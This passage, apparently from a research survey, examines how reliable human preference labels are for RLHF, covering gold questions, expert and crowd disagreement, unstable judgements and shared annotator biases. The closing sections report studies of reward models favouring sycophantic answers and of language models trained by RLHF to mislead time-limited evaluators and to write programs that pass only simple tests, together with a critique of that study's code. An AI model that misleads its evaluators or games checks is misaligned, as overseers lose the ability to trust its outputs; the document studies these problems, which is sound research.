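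If an annotator's effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially as the company added questions. But annotators can adjust their effort in response to the contract. When there are many questions, someone working comfortably above the pass mark is almost certain to get the bonus, and can ease off with little risk. The annotator's best level of effort therefore moves down towards the pass mark as the test improves, and the result stays uncertain for longer. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the company's shortfall, compared with a company that could observe effort directly, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts it by a little more than half.

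Liu, Wang and colleagues show that paying in proportion to the score does better. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so quadrupling n cuts it by three quarters. These results describe how fast the shortfall shrinks in large samples, and a company can't use them to decide how many questions to buy. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest between a few tens and about a hundred, because annotators can more easily game a smaller set.

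Their theory also implies that gold questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. To find such questions cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues run an existing reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep the ones it is most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. Some of the test questions were real gold questions, and others told the annotator which option to select. For both kinds, people who answered every test question correctly were more accurate on the ordinary pairs than people who missed at least one, but the difference was larger for the real gold questions.

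"Accurate" here means matching labels already in the dataset, so using a reward model to choose the questions can carry over errors in those labels. A reward model trained on the unanimous mistake about the hottest planet, for example, would favour the wrong answer with high confidence. That pair could then become a gold question, and annotators who knew the right answer would be penalised. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidates, which would help if the experts know the subject.

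Check questions with clear answers mostly test attention, even when their gold labels are correct. Someone who can't follow a medical argument may still recognise a rude or irrelevant answer and pass every time. Attentive annotators can also disagree with each other. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used attention checks when 468 people on Prolific assessed AI responses, but a typical person's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (an alpha of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement).

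### Experts and crowd annotators

If the problem is that annotators lack knowledge, the obvious remedy is to hire experts. MultiPref, a public dataset, allows a direct comparison of experts and ordinary crowd annotators because both groups judged the same pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the dataset contains 10,461 pairs, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowd annotators, from a pool of 227 people.

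*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared labels from experts and crowd annotators. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so about half the dataset had no single expert label without a rule for resolving disagreements. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd annotators did too. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group chose a winner while the other chose a tie.

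Chance could produce much of the difference between experts and crowd annotators. Suppose all four annotators came from the same population, and that population split 80 to 20 on every pair. Two annotators would both choose the majority's response 64% of the time and both choose the other 4% of the time. Among pairs where each group of two was unanimous, the groups would then choose opposite winners about 11% of the time, slightly more than the 9.2% Jha found. Jha gives no such baseline, so the 9.2% alone can't show that experts and crowd annotators judge differently.

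Another of Jha's results is better evidence of a systematic difference between the experts and the crowd. Three AI models that judged a sample of the pairs agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the two groups had the same preferences, an AI judge should agree with both about equally. The difference in agreement is modest, and we can't tell from it which group was right.

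How much the choice of annotators matters depends on how a developer uses the labels. Jha ranked six chatbots by expert labels and by crowd labels, and the order was the same. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots spread over the same range, changing the annotators would change the rank of at least one 86% of the time. A reward model learns from each label separately, so averaging over all of a chatbot's results won't necessarily reduce the effect of changing annotators on the model. Jha didn't test this by training reward models on each set of labels.

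The case for expert annotators is stronger when questions have definite answers. For the academic questions in Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues gave specialists step-by-step solutions that ended in the officially correct answer. The specialists found flaws in the reasoning of about 40% of them. The study did not compare the specialists with crowd workers, but checking only the final answers would have passed all of the flawed solutions.

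*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with the human coders who had classified texts for 14 research papers. The language models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did for 11 of the 14 papers, with an average alpha of 0.33 against 0.20. An alpha of 0.33 is still low, and the task was classifying texts, not choosing between chatbot answers. But the result helps explain why an annotator might be tempted to let a chatbot do the job.

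### Annotators who use AI, and what happens to them

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Both articles appeared in 404 Media, a technology news site. Some of the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, IBTimes Australia's summary of the second article. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that doing so was the surest way to be dismissed.

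The ordinary checks are poor at catching annotators who use chatbots. An annotator who pastes each pair into a chatbot would probably pass most gold questions, especially those that a reward model picked for being clear, and would often give the same answer to a repeated pair. The chatbot's judgements, with their weaknesses, would then be recorded as a person's. For example, the AI judges in Jha's study reversed their choice on between 24% and 45% of pairs when the two responses appeared in the opposite order.

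Companies therefore look for signs of AI use instead. Under internal guidelines quoted by IBTimes Australia, reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the guidelines describe as unreliable, and must look for repetitive phrasing, frequent em dashes and suspiciously fast work. They also mustn't tell annotators which signs raised suspicion. Mercor says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. An annotator who works quickly and often uses em dashes could show the same signs without using AI, and would find it hard to appeal without knowing the reason for the suspicion.

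HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an account of a *New Scientist* investigation, describes workers who create conversations and tests for training AI. One uses a chatbot, tells it to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, and says that only careless people get caught. Another used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same, with software that took screenshots at random moments. A third began by using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. In her case, strict quality control seems to have encouraged the AI use it was meant to prevent.

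Poor conditions can also produce bad labels even when annotators don't use AI. A contractor who had trained models for several companies told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. Liu, Wang and colleagues use a model of annotators that allows for random choices but not sabotage, because it treats guessing as the least effort an annotator can make.

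The bonus schemes also depend on companies keeping their side of the contract, because annotators who doubt they will get the promised money have less reason to work carefully. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a person who compared pairs of AI answers for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The company suspended the account for an unexplained breach of policy and paid nothing for the work. Chinese platforms often pay only once work meets a preset standard, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, so a worker can spend hours and earn nothing. casilli.fr's *New Report by AFP* reproduces a news agency report that GlobalLogic, a subcontractor helping to train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people after several complained about differences in pay.

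### What passing a screen establishes

Removing the annotators who do worst on checks does not always improve a dataset. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the annotator and the difficulty of the comparison. Stiennon and colleagues report that leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement "did not help". Low agreement can reflect hard material or a defensible difference of opinion as well as poor work, and a company that removes people for disagreeing does not distinguish between these causes. Statistical methods can estimate annotators' competence without gold labels, but they also require assumptions.

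Even well-qualified people would get some of each other's screening questions wrong. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons judged both by the researchers who created it and by experts they recruited. On 246 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels to 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. If either group's labels had been used as gold labels, the other group would have been marked wrong on nearly a third of these pairs.

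Passing the test therefore shows that an annotator can reproduce the judgements of whoever wrote the gold labels, at least on the test questions. That is enough if annotators are meant to extend the developer's judgement, but not if they are meant to supply facts or represent a community. OpenAI similarly wrote that its screening and guidance for InstructGPT did not guarantee that the models matched "the preferences of any broader group".

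## Whether an annotator's judgement is stable

An annotator who passes every screening test may still have no settled opinion about a pair of responses. The form requires an answer, so she gives one, and the training data doesn't distinguish it from a choice she would make every time. If she would have chosen differently on another day, her label is weak evidence of what she prefers, and even weaker evidence of anything her preference is meant to indicate.

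The obvious way to test whether an annotator's judgement is stable is to have her judge the same answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", although with so few people that difference could be chance. In some of the other cases, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. But they were judging answers to their own questions, which should be easier than judging answers to a stranger's.

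A repeat rate of 68% can arise in different ways. Leaving ties aside, suppose an annotator leans towards one response in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. She will repeat herself on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. If she instead always picks the same response on 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest, she will repeat herself on 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of pairs. Every label contains some information about her preferences in the first case, but nearly two thirds contain none in the second. Asking her about each pair twice can't distinguish these cases. Asking ten times could, because she would give the same answer all ten times on about 11% of pairs in the first case and 36% in the second.

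Narrower questions seem to get steadier answers. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike language models' responses are, annotators scored the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5. When they later saw some pairs again with the order reversed, they gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average change was a third of a point or less. The sample is tiny, and a five-point similarity score isn't directly comparable with a choice between two responses, but these annotators' judgements were mostly stable.

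### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political survey questions at different times, their answers were often so weakly related that many seemed to be responding almost at random. Researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator might give one when asked whether "Hi there! How can I help?" or "Hello! What can I do for you?" is the better reply to "Hello".

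The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. In some experiments, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher value when asked for a number. Suppose a chatbot declines to say whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The same annotator may find the answer balanced when thinking about fairness and evasive when thinking about usefulness. Both reactions are sincere, and a developer can learn something from each about what the annotator cares about.

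Annotators with stable preferences may still understand the question differently, a problem psychologists call measurement non-invariance. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may want practical steps. The result is close to what Coyne calls fragmentation.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to preference data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and treat constructed preferences cautiously while improving the questions. For measurement artifacts, which are answers that come from misreading the task, they recommend a better form or better screening. Only genuine preferences would go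 into training without reservation.

They accept that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be reasonable. They are concerned about answers that have no preference behind them, and about answers that change with wording or order, which a reward model shouldn't learn.

### The same annotator, similar items, different scores

Most preference datasets can't be used to check whether an annotator's judgement is stable, because the same person rarely judges the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that can. One is PRISM, the source of the South African president example. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the responses on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a score from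 1 to 100, which the annotator didn't see. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

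Both figures include differences that an attentive annotator ought to produce. PRISM annotators scored responses, which can differ greatly even when the prompts are similar. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator gave different scores to responses that differed at least slightly, as the task required. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, found 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%, which the paper doesn't reconcile with the 19.9%. PRISM annotators saw up to four models' responses to each opening prompt, so matching by prompt may pair competing responses from the same comparison.

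In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them, so similar prompts were often meant to deserve different scores. The 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores on four of those. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it records. Annotators gave the first an average of 28 and the second 51, as expected. By Ghafouri and colleagues' own breakdown, the annotator had scored the more harmful prompt higher in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases.

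The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent make a better test. Here 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. The rate varied by subject, from 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for two requests about manipulating a nuclear reactor. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and somebody might reasonably disagree about the reactor requests. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power, and annotators as a group scored the second 15 points lower. Even so, an annotator with a settled view of harm would probably not score one request 100 and the other 0, as one annotator did.

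### The exact repeats

In a stricter test on PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs with the same annotator, prompt, response and model. This left 44 cases, in which the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. In the best-known example, an annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. These scores form three pairs, so this annotator could account for three of the 44 cases.

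Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences and 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts. In one artifact, the chatbot had only repeated the user's words, and the annotator scored this 91 one time and 50 the other. They called the remaining case a genuine but unsettled preference; in it, an annotator gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot's agreement with a political statement. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the cases involving values or taste. They take this pattern as support for their categories. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so the pattern follows largely from how they sorted the cases.

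Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so, as they acknowledge, the 57% can't show how common non-attitudes are. Kirk and colleagues had earlier examined identical responses without selecting for disagreement. By coincidence, they also found 44 cases, in which one person scored the same answer to the same opening prompt more than once, usually because two closely related models had produced the same text. The median gap between a person's scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8, compared with a mean of 35.4 when different people scored identical responses.

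Neither set of 44 cleanly tests whether judgements are stable over time. The answers that Kirk and colleagues compared usually appeared together, so the small gaps mostly show that people can put two sliders in about the same place. The same problem seems likely in several of the examples that Ghafouri and colleagues published, although they describe their cases as judgements on different occasions. These examples are replies in the middle of a conversation, and from the second message onward PRISM shows two answers from the same model side by side. If the model produced the same text twice, the annotator saw two identical answers at once. The three scores for the greeting can't all come from one screen, though, since at most two answers from one model appear together.

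Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. That would make sense if the sliders started in the middle and some annotators moved only one, since someone who thinks two answers are identical has little reason to score both carefully.

### What inconsistency does to majority labels

Ghafouri and colleagues then used a different measure to test whether inconsistent annotators change a dataset's overall verdicts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same annotator's scores. The ratio is well below 1 if the annotator scored prompts on the same theme similarly, and near 1 if the theme made no difference.

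The half of annotators with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and mean harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. If so, collecting more labels won't average it out.

The scale's upper limit could produce part of this link. Suppose a lenient annotator scores three prompts about violence 70, 85 and 100, and three on other subjects 10, 25 and 40. A strict annotator gives every prompt 30 points more, up to the maximum, so she scores the violent prompts 100, 100 and 100 and the others 40, 55 and 70. Her ratio for violence is 0, while the lenient annotator's is about 0.2, but she looks more consistent only because the scale caps her scores. Careful distinctions can also make an annotator look less consistent. Someone who scores a safety question about self-harm differently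 from a dangerous one will vary more within that theme than someone who gives every mention of self-harm a 90.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. But 13.19 points is the difference between the mean ratings of the two halves of the annotators, so dropping one half would shift the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

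The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain the 18.6%, but the two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the figure may combine both filters. The verdicts were also unusually easy to flip, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many verdicts change just because the pool is smaller.

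Even with these corrections, choosing annotators by their consistency seems to change some safety labels, though the new labels are not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

A company couldn't easily do this filtering when hiring, because age, education, politics, psychological traits and experience of online abuse explained almost none of the variation in annotators' ratios. Some traits weakly predict how harmful people find a prompt, but they wouldn't help a recruiter guess how consistent someone will be. Li and colleagues found that heavy social media users and people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm scores, while more educated annotators gave lower ones.

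### Is it only noise?

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that statisticians already know how to handle noisy annotators, for example by adding a term for each person to the Bradley-Terry model. They reply that such a model treats all instability as the same kind of noise, varying only in amount, whereas a non-attitude should be thrown out and a constructed preference may only need a better question. This is a fair point about how to handle unstable answers, but their categories depend on the researchers' reading of each case, and they admit that two kinds of instability can look identical in the data.

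Random errors average out over enough labels, because they shrink the reward gap without changing its sign. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some inconsistency depends on wording and so pushes many labels the same way. Their evidence is the reactor pair and the link with leniency, though the link is doubtful for the reasons above.

They also doubt that inattention explains the inconsistencies, because these depend on the content and persist among people who pass attention checks. But people can pass a check and still be careless about a greeting. They argue that human judgements remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, in response to the view that preference data will matter less as developers turn to verifiable rewards. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data that companies use to train models, or how much they affect those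 models.

Cost is the most practical objection to repeating items, and the reply to it is convincing. In their example, five annotators judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and gives 100 repeats per annotator. Under the assumptions used earlier, that is close to the 110 or so needed to tell a careful annotator from one who guesses at random on one pair in five. Their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is too few for this.

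They recommend leaving at least 20 other items before repeating one, and preferably repeating it in a different session, so that annotators don't just remember their answers. For important datasets, they would add framing checks, in which annotators judge the same content under two wordings of the same question, such as "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy would spoil the check, because annotators would then be judging completeness too. They also suggest an "unsure" option, so that annotators can say they have no real opinion instead of inventing a preference.

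### Changes in an annotator's state

An annotator's judgement may also drift as she works. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators under prolonged stress may begin to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They distinguish this from differences between annotators, because the same person would judge differently under different conditions.

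They use a simple model to show how such a change could affect a chatbot. Suppose that 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and that strain raises their chance of choosing the more comforting response by 15 percentage points. That response's overall share of the vote then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. If annotators would otherwise have split evenly between the two responses, the comforting one now gets 53% of the vote, and the best-fitting reward gap rises from 0 to about 0.12.

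Training can enlarge the effect of strained annotators. In the ideal solution to the usual training problem, a change in the reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of one over the other by e^(change/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, a change of 0.12 would more than triple the odds of the comforting response. Collecting more labels would not remove the effect if the proportion of strained annotators stayed the same.

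All these numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any annotators. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material, and they say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Their central prediction is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content. Only a company with its annotators' work histories could test this.

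They also plan a pilot study on three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, using 200 prompts, some about subjects such as grief and loneliness and others neutral. The pilot would test whether their measures of a comforting style work. It would not test whether stress causes that style, and hardly could, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference tuning.

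A company could learn more by showing an annotator some pairs at both the beginning and end of a shift, or before and after a batch of disturbing material. The timing matters because an annotator who is exhausted both times may give the same answer twice.

### Consistent answers to a different question

Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid judgement. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, since an annotator who learns between two sessions that an answer contains a false statistic should change her label. Consistency isn't sufficient, as the five annotators who all chose Mercury showed. An annotator can also be consistent because she is answering a different question from the one she was asked.

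Suppose a user writes that his father has just died and asks what he needs to do. Response A lists the death certificate, the bank and the funeral director, while Response B offers sympathy and asks how he is coping. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and always chooses A, while another takes it to mean supportive and always chooses B. Both would pass a check that shows them the same pair again to see whether their choice changes. But if the developer wanted to know which response gives the user more practical information, the second annotator's labels are consistently wrong, even though they accurately reflect her preference.

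The developer might read this split as a difference in values and build a separate reward model for each annotator. But if both would agree that A is more informative and B is kinder, they may disagree only about what a word means, and the developer should rewrite the question instead. Interviews can reveal this, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest talking to 10 to 20 annotators about how they reached their judgements. Another method, differential item functioning analysis, tests for questions that groups of annotators answer differently even though they otherwise judge alike. Like the five-group test for InstructGPT, it would miss a misreading that every annotator shared.

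## Errors that many annotators share

Annotators can make the same mistakes, such as misreading the question, trusting confident prose too easily, or running out of time to check a long answer. Collecting more labels corrects such errors only if different annotators make them on different items.

If annotators are each right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of five is right about 90% of the time and a majority of 25 more than 99%. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people on Prolific to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, using online research. The average annotator matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. Taking the most common judgement on each sentence, among an average of five or six annotators, raised this only to 80.6%.

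The shortfall suggests that annotators tended to misjudge the same sentences. For example, they might be right 88% of the time on four fifths of the sentences and only 23.5% of the time on the rest, perhaps because popular websites repeat the mistake. Under those assumptions, one annotator would be right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote of five would be right 80.6% of the time, as in the study. A majority vote of a hundred would get almost all of the easier sentences right and almost all of the misleading ones wrong, so accuracy would stay at about 80%.

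A reward model has to predict labels from the text, so it can learn errors that many annotators share. If most annotators like numbered lists, for example, the model can lower its log-loss by giving lists a higher score, and it will then do so on prompts that no annotator has seen. Accidental misclicks don't favour any particular kind of response, because nothing in the text predicts them.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) found many harmless slips in the labels that Anthropic released in 2022. Eight highly ranked reward models all contradicted the original label on 7% of pairs. The researchers had three new annotators judge 40 of these pairs. Of the original labels that most of the new annotators also rejected, 64% were plain mislabelling. In one case, a user who liked board games for a date asked for other ideas, and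 the label favoured a response that suggested board games again. This method is poor at finding shared errors, though, because it only examines labels that the reward models contradict.

### Confident mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied what annotators' overall scores leave out. The language models they used are now far out of date, but the experiments are still useful because they mainly test the annotators. One group of annotators scored 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error, including refusals, repetition, factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting something in the user's request).

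Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were too rare to support any conclusion. The regression could use only the errors that the second group marked, so the estimated effect of factual errors may be small partly because that group missed some of them.

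A further experiment suggests that annotators miss many factual errors, especially in confident answers. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Other instructions asked for technical language or for words suitable for a child. Annotators checked the 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked a sample of about 300. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

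| Hidden instruction | Annotators found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In a study by Hosking and colleagues, annotators reported factual errors in cautious responses at 57% of the researchers' rate, but in assertive responses at only 9% of the researchers' rate. Annotators also under-reported inconsistency more when responses were assertive. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors they reported. The researchers used the most common verdict on each response, so the missing errors are mostly ones that at least half of the annotators overlooked.

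The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they rest on only about 60 responses per instruction, and they could be biased because the researchers knew what they were testing. The annotators' figures are harder to dismiss. The annotators reported about a third as many factual errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, and nothing suggests that the assertive responses were more accurate.

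Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response to a different prompt, and annotators scored it lower than the proper response more than 97% of the time. But the annotators also marked these misplaced responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their answers to a separate question. So even if annotators rate each dimension of quality separately, as Coyne recommends, their judgements may still influence one another.

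More assertive responses also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't measure how much of the score was due to tone.

### Length, lists and agreement with the user

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar problems in 2,500 of the labelled pairs used to train several open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These figures alone don't show that annotators were wrong, because responses with lists or technical terms may also contain better information.

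To separate style from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, annotators slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but a strong reward model tended to score responses with those features higher (+0.36). Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the annotators' majority choice on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from it on more than half.

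A reward model can acquire a bias that its annotators don't have. In the original training pairs, a technical response may have won because it was more accurate, and the reward model may have learned to reward technical words instead of accuracy. Annotators did share the reward models' preference for lists, though, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of pairs.

Training can enlarge even a small bias, as in the earlier example of annotators under strain. If the reward model attributes the 54.4% win rate to jargon itself, then by the same calculation, training multiplies the odds of the response with jargon by almost six. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among preferred ones and that RLHF greatly amplifies this bias towards length.

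Removing the bias toward longer answers is difficult because the longer answer is sometimes better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted a longer response.

Some newer reward models overcorrect for length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking, which belongs to the same Skywork series that the Rufus-Air recipe used. For each school maths problem in a set, they prepared a short correct answer, a wrong answer of about the same length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model was much better at choosing the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training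 data to reduce length bias, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

All five reward models had a problem with uncertainty similar to the one Hosking and colleagues found in people. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. A wrong answer should score higher with this warning, but the models usually scored it lower. Adding the warning to a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

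To test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, the reward models favoured the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. A recent Skywork model had the lowest rate, but another recent model had a rate of 58%.

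Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from the network's internal state. This didn't work for sycophancy, because it also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. We can't tell from the study how much of each bias came from annotators, since the underlying language models and the selection of training data probably contributed too. The study also mostly covers questions with definite answers, so it provides less evidence about advice or creative writing.

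Human labels can sometimes weaken a stylistic bias. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an older reward model, one of which was also trained on Anthropic's labels. With those labels, the estimated effect of eloquence on a response's score fell from +1.40 points to +0.81, while that of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, so the annotators evidently rewarded more than good writing.

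### When training rewards what annotators miss

If annotators overlook certain kinds of mistakes, RLHF could teach a language model to make them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to test this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. They distinguish an output's true correctness from human approval, which is whether an annotator with limited time accepts it. The reward used in training is a third measure, an automatic proxy for human approval.

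In one task, the language model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Annotators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the language model with a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on preference labels from Arena.

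In the other task, programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. In a pilot, such annotators had usually written only two or three simple tests, so training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

RLHF increased how often annotators approved outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. Annotators also made more mistakes. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, counting only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

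| Task and training reward | Time limit | Annotators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues concluded that standard RLHF had unintentionally taught the models to mislead people. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious bugs in the training code. The reward models for the question task never received the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The language model received only about the first tenth of a typical passage. By GPT-4o's estimate,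 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text.

With so little information, the language model had little chance of learning to give correct answers, but it could still learn to give convincing ones. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that annotators found hard to read.

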